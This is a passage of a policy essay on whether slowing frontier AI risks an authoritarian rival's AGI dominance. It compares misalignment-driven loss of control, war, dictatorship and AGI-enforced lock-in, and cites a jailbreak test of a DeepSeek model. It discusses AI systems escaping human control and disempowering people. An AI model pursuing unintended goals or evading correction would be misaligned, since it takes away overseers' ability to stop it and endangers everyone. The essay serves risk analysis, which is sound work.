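# Weighing AI restraint when both choices risk catastrophe: misaligned AI against an authoritarian rival's AGI

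## The claim that holding back AI could also end in catastrophe

In AI policy, restraint means any deliberate limit on the speed or scope of work on the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. Its supporters mostly fear that developers will build something nobody can control. Opponents often agree that this could happen but argue that holding back could end just as badly, because an authoritarian state, in practice China, might reach the most powerful AI first, or because a shift in power between China and the United States might start a war. If they are right, nobody can settle the matter by pointing to the worst possible outcome, since either choice could end in catastrophe.

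Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but in a very capable one it could lead to loss of control, in which humans become unable to correct or stop AI systems. The worst result would be human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A country's lead is the number of months its best AI systems are ahead of another country's. A decisive strategic advantage is much larger, enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The rival worst case is the catastrophe that opponents of restraint expect restraint to make more likely, chiefly an authoritarian state gaining such an advantage through AGI.

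The question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call. President Trump rejected the proposal, citing the American lead over China, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

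### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case against relying on caution runs as follows.

1. A cautious person avoids any option whose worst case is a catastrophe.
2. Building AGI fast has a catastrophic worst case: humans lose control of a misaligned system.
3. Restraint has a catastrophic worst case too: an authoritarian rival gets AGI first and dominates everyone else, or the change in the balance of power leads to war.
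4. So a cautious person must avoid both options, and caution is no help in choosing between them.

Many people accept both premise 2 and premise 3. Amodei calls building too fast reckless and warns in the same sentence that not building at all may hand AI to authoritarian powers. His company, Anthropic, raises the second fear in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which describes an "authoritarian triumph" achieved with American computing power.

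Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions premise 3. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China carries on, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in one frontier model would turn into military domination, and why factors such as manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He also asks why, if AI did become powerful enough to override those factors, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. This last question connects the two premises, because the rival worst case requires AI strong enough to defeat every other source of national power, and people worry, in Beijing as much as in California, about losing control of AI that strong.

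These doubts don't defeat the argument in the form above, because premise 1 requires only that a catastrophe be possible. Philosophers usually add a modest requirement to exclude fanciful catastrophes. One version that Boyer-Kassem discusses in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* applies where a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leads from an activity to a catastrophe. A chain from slowdown to Chinese lead to domination probably meets that requirement, and so does a chain from AGI to loss of control. Bauschard's questions matter more later, when someone has to estimate how likely each chain is.

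### Sunstein's paralysis objection

This form of argument is older than the dispute over AGI. Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, developed it to criticize the precautionary principle, an idea in environmental and health regulation that people often sum up as "better safe than sorry".

*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) distinguishes weak versions of the precautionary principle from strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein does not object to this version. He criticizes the strong version, under which regulators must act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. As he defines it, the risk need only meet a minimal threshold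 of plausibility. The standard example is the statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

Sunstein objects that a regulator who takes the strong version seriously cannot do anything. His example is arsenic in American drinking water. The existing limit was 50 parts per billion, which on the worst-case estimate might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. That estimate favours a stricter limit of 10 parts per billion, but the stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year, and heavy spending may itself cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. On the low-end estimate that Sunstein cites, every $7 million that regulation costs leads to one statistical death, so $200 million could mean as many as 30 deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would push people towards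 private wells with high levels of contamination. The strong version therefore forbids both strict and lax regulation, because each carries a possible risk to health.

He finds the same problem in many places. Regulation can forfeit "opportunity benefits", as when long testing keeps a drug from patients it would have saved. It can also create substitute risks, which are hazards that appear or grow because of the regulation. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more use of coal. Limits on naval exercises may protect whales and dolphins but leave the Navy less prepared for war. The naval case is the closest to AI, where the rival worst case is also a substitute risk because restraint meant to improve safety could weaken the country.

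Sunstein states the objection most sharply in a longer paper, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), where he argues that the principle fails because "it leads in no directions at all". He thinks people believe it guides them only because they look through a narrow "viewscreen" that shows some risks and hides the rest. His explanation applies to both camps. Restraint seems obviously cautious to someone who considers only runaway AI, as speed does to someone who considers only China.

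In *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle*, Clarke (2005) applied the objection to proposals to halt or restrict research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He argued that versions of the precautionary principle strong enough to justify significant restrictions lead to contradictory recommendations, while weaker versions avoid the contradictions but cannot justify the restrictions.

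The second half of this dilemma is less damaging than it looks. A weak principle cannot justify a slowdown by itself, but it does rebut the claim that nobody need act until scientists have proved the danger. A supporter of restraint can accept the weak principle and then argue from estimates that the risks of speed are larger than those of slowing down, and the dilemma gives no reason to reject that argument.

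### What follows, and what does not

People draw two different conclusions from premises 1 to 4, and often switch between them. The strong conclusion is that restraint is no more cautious than racing. The weak conclusion is that the two risks must be compared.

The premises support only the weak conclusion. Two options can both risk disaster without the disasters being equally likely or equally bad. A seat belt can trap a driver in a burning car, but wearing one is still the cautious choice because crashes in which the belt saves a life are far more common. Premise 1 is wrong to treat caution as a ban on every option with a terrible worst case. Hardly anyone is cautious in that sense, because it would rule out almost every large decision. If caution means preferring the option with less overall risk of catastrophe, a cautious person can choose between the two once someone has estimated the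 risks.

Sunstein's arsenic figures are another example. The strict limit looks better if we compare only the worst cases, which are more than 100 deaths a year under the lax limit and about 30 under the strict one. But the strict limit might save as few as six lives, and then the 30 deaths would outweigh them. The official has to work out which estimates to believe, which is difficult but possible.

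Sunstein draws only the weak conclusion. In the 2002 article he considers the reply that one risk may deserve more attention than the others, and he welcomes it as a step towards weighing all the risks on the facts. Even the Wingspread participants leaned this way. Their full statement, printed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, includes a demand to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action", but Sunstein's quotation leaves that sentence out. His later article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* goes further and defends special precautions against catastrophic worst cases, but it warns that irreversible harms may lie on all sides and that regulation may cause some of them.

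The weak conclusion has its own difficulty, because perhaps nobody can make the comparison. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) discusses situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, and mentions human extinction through AI as a risk that some people see this way. Regulators in that position may be drawn to maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein sees serious problems with using maximin when removing one worst case creates uncertain risks elsewhere, as restraint does according to premise 3.

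He does offer partial help by pointing out that a regulator can sometimes choose without exact figures if the uncertainty has limits. A rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having anywhere in that range. The method may well fail for AI, where the possible gains and losses are both extreme. But that failure would not support the strong conclusion, because not knowing which option is safer is not evidence that they are equally safe.

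### How the argument bears on different kinds of restraint

"Restraint" covers proposals that differ a great deal, and premise 3 is much more plausible of some than of others.

This claim is strongest against pacing by one country, which means slowing capability gains without stopping development. Parrack describes a version in which companies keep deploying AI but run research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power they devote to it. If American companies did this and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would shrink. Suppose the lead is five months and China's speed stays the same. A three-month delay would leave the United States two months ahead, while a twelve-month delay would put it seven months behind. The claim therefore depends heavily on the length of the slowdown and on whether China's progress is independent of American progress.

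Amodei wants two kinds of coordinated pacing. In the first, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. That would ease competition among those companies, but China would remain outside the agreement, so premise 3 would apply much as before. In the second, democratic governments would attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. If China joined such an agreement, the danger would be cheating. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks the deal would need either strong verification or terms so limited that a breach would not bring an existential military advantage. A ban on certain dangerous uses of AI might meet that test. A broad limit on the speed of development would be far harder to secure, since each side could gain enormously by breaking it.

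Premise 3 as written does not apply to a worldwide halt, meaning an enforced stop to frontier development everywhere, because no rival reaches AGI first while the halt holds. A halt could still end badly if a secret project succeeded while every competitor stood still, or if enforcement led to conflict. It would also delay AI's benefits, a loss that Sunstein would count as a risk in its own right. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a long halt would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. An objector who wants to show that a halt could end in catastrophe has to argue from these possibilities, not only from China's position in the present race.

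### A twelve-month slowdown as a worked example

If American developers alone slowed down for twelve months, each would reach every new level of capability a year later than with no slowdown, but would keep selling the models it already has. Chinese developers would set their own pace. This is a demanding test for restraint because the delay is longer than the American lead in research, which Parrack puts at only a few months.

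Both options carry all the dangers. China might overtake the United States even without a slowdown, and a slowdown might only postpone a loss of control. The choice should depend on how much a slowdown changes the probability of each outcome and on how bad that outcome would be.

| Outcome | What it means | How the slowdown could change its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems | Lower if developers use the year for safety work; higher if a less careful developer takes over the lead |
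| Rival domination | An authoritarian state gains a decisive strategic advantage through AGI | Higher if China catches up and a lead in AI really secures such an advantage |
| War | The contest over AI leads to a major armed conflict | Lower if the slowdown calms a rival that fears falling behind; higher if it tempts one side to exploit a weakness |
| Dictatorship | Someone inside a country, possibly a democracy, uses AI to seize lasting power | Lower if institutions use the time to prepare; higher if the slowdown puts AI in fewer hands |

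The last row is easy to forget in an argument about China. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) rightly lists it separately from a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries, because a democracy can lose its freedom even if an authoritarian rival doesn't build AGI first.

For each outcome, let *p* be its probability without the slowdown, *q* its probability with the slowdown, and *b* how bad it would be. The slowdown changes the expected harm by the sum of (*q* − *p*) × *b* over the four rows. A negative total favours the slowdown. The sum should count each disaster only once, so a war that ends in Chinese domination belongs in only one row. A complete account would also add the harm from the slowdown delaying benefits by a year.

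Two cases with invented numbers show how the sum works. In both, a slowdown leaves the chances of war and dictatorship unchanged. In the first case, it cuts the chance of losing control from 10 percent to 8 percent and raises the chance of rival domination from 4 percent to 5 percent. The slowdown is then the better choice unless rival domination is more than twice as bad as loss of control. In the second case, it cuts the chance of losing control only to 9.5 percent and raises the chance of rival domination to 6 percent. The slowdown is then the worse choice unless loss of control is more than four times as bad as rival domination. The better choice differs between the two cases, although premises 2 and 3 are true in both.

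## Recognising the caution frame and the competition frame

The sum in the worked example requires an estimate for every outcome, but most people come to this debate with one outcome in mind. Holden Karnofsky (2021), an American writer on the long-term risks of AI, described the two usual starting points in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. People in the "caution" frame worry most that moving too fast will lead to a bad outcome for everyone. People in the "competition" frame worry most that the wrong government or company will get powerful AI first. You can usually guess from a speaker's frame which rows of the table they will fill in carefully and which they will cover in a single sentence.

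### What people in each frame fear and recommend

The worst outcome in the caution frame is misaligned AI that pushes humans aside or wipes them out. The next worst is what Karnofsky calls Adversarial Technological Maturity, in which countries that already have extremely advanced technology expand as fast as they can to outpace each other, and perhaps go to war. A totalitarian regime could entrench itself permanently in the process. So people in the caution frame worry about dictators and wars too, but they blame haste and mistrust, whereas people in the competition frame would blame the victory of a particular side.

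The two frames lead to different advice. Someone in the caution frame might work on trust between the major powers, for instance through an AI version of Pugwash, the conference that aims to reduce the risk of military conflict. They might also discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI research, and ask companies to think harder before they publish results or scale them up. Someone in the competition frame asks who will make the decisions when the technology arrives, and might push for more investment in less authoritarian countries or try to speed up a company whose leaders seem wise.

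Karnofsky admits that the division is a simplification. A cautious person may want to move fast now so that one country builds a lead large enough to take its time later. A government may also win the race and then use its position to prevent the hostile scramble that cautious people fear. The reasons a speaker gives for a policy are therefore a better sign of their frame than the policy itself.

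He expected the competition frame to attract more support than it deserves, for five reasons:

- People get more excited about helping good guys beat bad guys than about sparing everyone a disaster with impersonal causes, such as sloppy design.
- They tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are.
- Speeding up a favoured country or company is lucrative and exciting work, and slowing things down is much less so.
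- Falling behind a frightening rival is easy to picture, while the dangers in the caution frame are abstract.
- Misaligned AI in particular sounds like science fiction, so people who worry about it have trouble getting a hearing.

Karnofsky offers no data for any of this, and his reasons bear on how popular the competition frame will be, not whether it is right. A critic could list similar reasons why people might favour the caution frame. For example, people who study runaway AI for a living may well find it easier to imagine than a foreign security service with better software. Karnofsky himself puts "serious weight on both frames".

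He thinks the right weighting depends heavily on how hard it is to build AI that does what its developers intend. If that is very hard, rushing makes the worst outcome much more likely. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it, so who gets there first matters most. Specialists disagreed widely about this when he wrote. He cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some put the chance that AI not doing what its developers intend would drastically worsen the future below 5 percent, and others put it above 95 percent.

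### Three policies seen from both frames

People in both frames can support publishing safety research. Karnofsky lists technical work on alignment among the few things that seem helpful whichever frame is right. A cautious person wants every developer to have it, including Chinese ones. A competitive person also has a reason to share it, since a runaway system built in China would endanger Americans. They disagree over alignment research that also makes AI systems better products. Training AI systems on human feedback, one of Karnofsky's examples of alignment work, does this, and a competitive person might want to keep such methods at home. Methods for testing whether a model is dangerous reveal less to a rival. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a dialogue in which the American and Chinese governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models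 before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development.

People in the competition frame disagree about export controls on advanced chips, even though these look like a pure competition policy. The controls slow the rival without slowing the country that imposes them, and Bessent defended them to a House committee on those grounds, as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported. Denying China chips makes sense if the race ends when somebody builds AGI, but selling them makes sense if winning means a world that runs on American technology, as David Sacks defined it while he was the White House's AI adviser. Cautious people also have reasons on both sides, since a longer American lead could give American developers room to slow down, but the controls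 may destroy the trust that a joint agreement would need. Amodei supports both export controls and pacing, which is consistent if he wants to use the lead for safety.

The twelve-month slowdown by American developers alone divides the frames most sharply. A cautious person sees a year for safety work and diplomacy, while a competitive person sees a year for China to gain ground. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent expressing the second view: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." His claim that America can't pause depends on his prediction that China won't, so someone who shared all his fears could still accept a slowdown if China joined it, or if the American lead were long enough to survive it. Likewise, a cautious person should oppose the slowdown if it would probably put a less careful developer in front.

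### The frames in the argument of 2026

President Trump gave the competition frame its best-known slogan on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei proposed pacing. When a reporter in Ireland asked whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". As *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports, he accepted that some regulation was needed but said critics were raising "things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks, but did not explain how. With an explanation, this would be an important argument, because it would give cautious people a reason to race. The next day he wrote on his social network that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres served only Chinese interests, according to Anews' *Trump says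 US has vast regulatory power over AI firms* (2026).

Bessent has gone further than Trump in describing what defeat would mean. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On 8 September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter", and indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* adds that he seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. He told the House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", which is nearly the same as the first item on Karnofsky's list.

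Prominent people also used the caution frame that month, many of them inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train AI models, warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. According to RedState's *Trump* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei's proposal followed within days, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt similar measures. Karnofsky's expectations fit the White House better than they fit these executives, who asked for limits on a very lucrative business.

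Chinese speakers have used both frames. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered Trump by warning against "malicious competition" and appealing to the well-being of all humanity, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said at a conference in Malaysia that China was pressing for leadership in AI because it would never allow any country to dominate the field. Many American officials could make the same argument for US leadership.

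Identifying a speaker's frame does not settle which policy would serve that speaker's aims. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list being overtaken by the rival among the dangers of racing, along with war and loss of control. They point out that at most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Someone who fears a Chinese victory most still has to show that an all-out race makes one less likely.

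### Who promotes the race story

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines where the American story of a race with China comes from and how the technology industry used it to argue for policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu presents much of the material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which follows the story from 2017, when China announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The article compares companies' statements about China with what they wanted from the American government at the time.

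Companies that invoke competition with China often stand to gain from the policies they support. At a 2018 Senate hearing prompted by his company's Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support requests as different as faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that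 Lu cites, Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Chip exports are the most revealing case, because companies that all describe AI as a race draw opposite conclusions about them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tight controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Describing AI as a race evidently leaves a company considerable freedom to favour the policy that suits it.

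*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, identifies a related theme that it calls "AI nationalism". One witness, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, argued against American rules by warning senators not to adopt China's, which presented China as a country that regulates AI too much to be worth copying. Sacks also argued against American rules when he praised the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, but he did so by suggesting that China might not regulate AI at all.

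Lu's evidence is a set of well-chosen examples. They establish that the story was useful to the companies, but they can't show how much policy would have differed without it, since officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Lu also argues that the story misdescribes Chinese aims, and Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. This objection is stronger than the one about motives because it concerns whether the story is true.

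Companies can profit from fear of China while China is a real danger, just as a smoke alarm company profits from fear of house fires, which do happen. Lu grants that some who tell the story sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns. But companies have paid for much of the repetition, so hearing the claim frequently is weak evidence that it is true. This doesn't weaken evidence that is independent of the companies' word. On 8 September, for example, three American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American AI models. The agencies may have motives of their own, but outsiders can in principle check the accusation.

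The same discount applies to people who ask for restraint. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies begging for regulation looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", and Bessent warned that large laboratories might capture the regulators and shut out competitors. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The magazine Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Almost everyone who knows enough to speak on the subject has something at stake, so an assessor who dismissed interested parties would have very few informed sources.

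### A probability on one side and a description on the other

The frames do most damage when an assessment gives a probability for one catastrophe and only describes the other. An assessment based on RedState's article could make this mistake, because the article gives a figure for Hubinger's danger, more than 10 percent within a decade, but none for Trump's, that China wins. Bessent likewise says how bad it would be *if* China pulled away, which is a claim about *b* in the worked example's notation, but not how likely that is.

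The mistake can favour either side. Suppose an assessor writes that a twelve-month slowdown would cut the chance of losing control by one percentage point but would let China rule the world. One point looks trivial next to that, but only because the reader has implicitly treated Chinese rule as certain. If the slowdown raised the chance of Chinese rule by only half a point, the trade would be two-to-one, as in the first invented case above, and the slowdown could well be the better choice. An assessor in the caution frame can make the opposite mistake by quoting Hubinger's 10 percent and then dismissing China as a story that companies tell, which implicitly gives the other worst case a probability of zero.

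Even if everyone accepted Hubinger's figure, it would not be enough for the comparison, because it is an estimate of the total danger and not of how much a year's delay would change it. An assessor who can give only a rough range for each catastrophe should give both ranges, and one who has no idea about either should not give a number for just one.

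## Listing the worst outcomes and ranking how bad they are

An assessor who has estimated a range for the probability of each catastrophe still needs to judge how bad each one would be, which is the quantity *b* in the worked example. A worldwide halt adds a fifth outcome to the four in that example, because somebody would have to enforce the halt, and an enforcer with the power to inspect every large data centre on earth could become oppressive.

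| Outcome | What makes it likelier | How |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI | Both, mainly racing | Racing leaves less time for safety work; restraint by one country can give a less careful developer the lead |
| Lasting domination by an authoritarian state | Both, mainly restraint | Restraint by one country lets its rival catch up; racing gives the rival better models to copy |
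| Great-power war | Both | Racing may provoke a preventive war; restraint may tempt a rival to exploit a weakness |
| Dictatorship at home | Both | Racing gives rulers powerful AI before the law has adapted; restraint can leave AI in a few hands |
| Oppressive enforcement regime | Mainly restraint | A halt needs intrusive inspection that may outlast its purpose; a disaster caused by racing could also prompt harsh emergency controls |

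The last row matters a great deal for a halt but hardly matters for a twelve-month slowdown by American developers alone, which wouldn't require anyone to police other countries.

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, adds two families of scenarios that aren't in the table. In one, people misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. In the other, which he calls a "hot mess", many failures add up to a disaster without a single cause. He guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be in this second way. He also warns that restricting strong models to trusted users makes misuse harder but concentrates power, which Sunstein would call a substitute risk.

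### A rival's AGI could be misaligned too

Restraint that lets China build AGI first could still lead to runaway AI, because an authoritarian state may fail to control the AGI it builds. Everyone would then face extinction or disempowerment, including that state's rulers. A rival can achieve lasting domination only if it wins the race and keeps control of its AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown raises the chance of China building AGI first by ten percentage points. Suppose also that China would lose control of its AGI 30 percent of the time and the United States 20 percent of the time. Of those ten points, China would lose control in three and dominate in seven. American developers would have lost control in two of the ten anyway, so the change of leader adds one point to the risk of extinction or disempowerment and seven to the risk of domination. These added risks have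 to be weighed against whatever the extra year of safety work achieves. The more careless you think Chinese developers are, the more the change of leader adds to the risk of extinction or disempowerment and the less it adds to the risk of domination.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are less careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. The post also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

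The second finding is weaker evidence of misalignment than it looks, because it measures how easily people can misuse a model, and a model that helps a criminal is doing what a human asked. The publication record is a little more relevant, although a laboratory can test its models without telling anyone. Anthropic also expects a close race to push developers in both countries to release models with less testing. If so, a slowdown that used up most of the American lead could make American AI more dangerous once it ended.

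### Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined existential risk broadly enough to include futures in which people survive. An existential catastrophe either ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for a good future. He sorted such catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, which is roughly the point at which a civilisation has developed all the major technologies it can. There are four classes:

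- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

A misaligned AI killing everyone seems to belong under human extinction, unless the AI survives and goes on to develop technology of its own. Flawed realisation may then be the better label, because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Permanent disempowerment is also a flawed realisation. A permanent dictatorship, whether foreign or domestic, is a flawed realisation if the regime keeps developing technology, and permanent stagnation if it freezes technology to protect itself. An enforcement regime that never lifted its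 ban would also be permanent stagnation. A great-power war fits one of the four classes only if it kills everyone or civilisation never recovers. Any of these outcomes would count as subsequent ruination if it came only after humanity had reached technological maturity with good prospects.

In Bostrom's sense, an outcome short of extinction is an existential catastrophe only if the damage is permanent. Forty years of Chinese hegemony followed by reform would not count, though it could ruin a great many lives. Outcomes in the same class can also differ enormously. Flawed realisation covers both a comfortable world without political freedom and a worldwide prison camp, so the classes can't replace a ranking.

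### Lives lost and life under the regime

Extinction would kill more than eight billion people. The worst governments of the twentieth century killed over 100 million civilians, according to *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan. He argues that these governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. People don't want to change that much, so rulers threatened them and carried out the threats on a huge scale to make them credible. Some victims, such as aristocrats under communism and Jews under Nazism, could not have changed even if they had wanted to, so the regimes built camps for them or resorted to mass murder.

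If Caplan is right about the motive, a dictatorship that ran on AI might be less violent, because a ruler whose machines do the work and the policing has little need to remake anyone's character. But he also has little need to keep people healthy, educated or alive. Historical death tolls are therefore a poor guide to how many people such a regime would kill, which could be fewer or more.

Life also differs greatly from one authoritarian regime to another. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats totalitarianism as a kind of autocracy that enforces complete subservience. China under Mao fits that description, but Caplan notes that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives. Most people in China today presumably think their lives are worth living, and extinction would end those lives along with everyone else's. Judged by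 deaths and daily life, extinction is far worse than worldwide rule by anything like the present Chinese government, but it is much harder to compare extinction with Stalinism that never ends.

### Whether AI would make a dictatorship permanent

Totalitarian regimes have not lasted long so far. Hitler's fell in war after less than thirteen years, and Soviet rule became less murderous after Stalin's death and ended in 1991. Caplan, previewing his chapter on Econlib (2005), asked whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or the world just had good luck. He thinks their survival depends on succession, because a new leader may not share the old one's convictions. A totalitarian state with freer neighbours has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall behind, and what they see there demoralises them. So he most feared technology that solves the succession problem and movement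 towards a world government, which would leave no freer neighbours.

On Econlib (2008) he quoted his estimate from the chapter of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this was guesswork, and it is not an estimate of what would follow from a Chinese lead in AI. He also worried that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for such a government. He wrote that countries that unite against threats to humanity should consider "that unification itself is the greater threat". That warning applies to the last row of the table.

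*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, applies Caplan's question to AGI. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to remove nearly everything that has ended past regimes.

Succession is the easiest to remove, since AI systems don't age. A founder could store his wishes in an artificial mind that had studied them in detail, or possibly in a digital copy of his own brain, and later officials could consult it about situations he never foresaw. Copies in many places would survive a local disaster. Copying errors would not build up, because a computer can store the same data several times and use the version most copies agree on. The chance that random faults corrupt the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Protecting a long computation of *w* steps in this way increases it to only about *w* log *w* steps.

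Many rulers have fallen because soldiers refused to fire or generals joined a coup. A regime whose army and police consisted of loyal AI systems would not depend on people who might defect. Anthropic makes the same point about China, arguing that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers and that powerful AI may end that need.

The AI systems might change their aims as they learned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime could give hard decisions to a copy of the AI restored to its original state, or have many slightly different systems vote. A very conservative regime could ban any line of thought that might lead to new values, or stop technological progress altogether. Revolt and foreign attack would be hopeless if the regime already had undisputed military and economic dominance, because it could build a larger number of loyal AI systems than all its opponents combined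 and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from arming.

They are especially confident that such a society could last for millions of years on Earth. But they argue only that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and their argument depends on three conditions that a Chinese lead might not meet. First, the regime must have AI that reliably does what it wants. If nobody learns how to build that, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, which belongs in a different row. Second, the regime must have dominance over the whole world or the consent of most of its great powers. A China that was a year ahead in AI but still faced other nuclear powers would have neither. Third, somebody must want the arrangement to last forever.

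Solving the succession problem might not prolong dictatorships much by itself. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Caplan could still be right that new leaders were the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But Sandberg's figure suggests that most dictators fall for other reasons, so loyal machines would probably do more to keep a regime in power than an immortal leader would.

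Other writers on the long-term future are less sure about permanence. *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, a question on the same forum, points out that the heirs of any dynasty drift away from the founder's temperament within a few generations. This objection applies to families but not to an AI system that can be copied exactly, because such a system needs no heirs. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky calls his own main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". William MacAskill is more worried in his paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he thinks mechanisms for very lasting control, including institutions enforced by AGI, are fairly likely to appear within our lifetimes, though he is not very confident of this.

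A dictatorship with obedient AGI seems much more likely to last than Hitler's or Stalin's was. Even so, China getting AGI first is a different event from a permanent dictatorship. The odds are different again for a regime enforcing a halt on AGI. If the halt worked, the enforcers would have no AGI and would still depend on human inspectors and police, who can defect. That check on their power would disappear if they secretly built AGI for themselves.

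### The best case for each ranking

The case for ranking extinction as worse than dictatorship is that it kills everyone and leaves no chance of recovery. People under a dictatorship can still love their children and enjoy their dinner, and they may one day overthrow the regime. The ruler or his successors may also become less harsh. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, this argument is nearly enough on its own.

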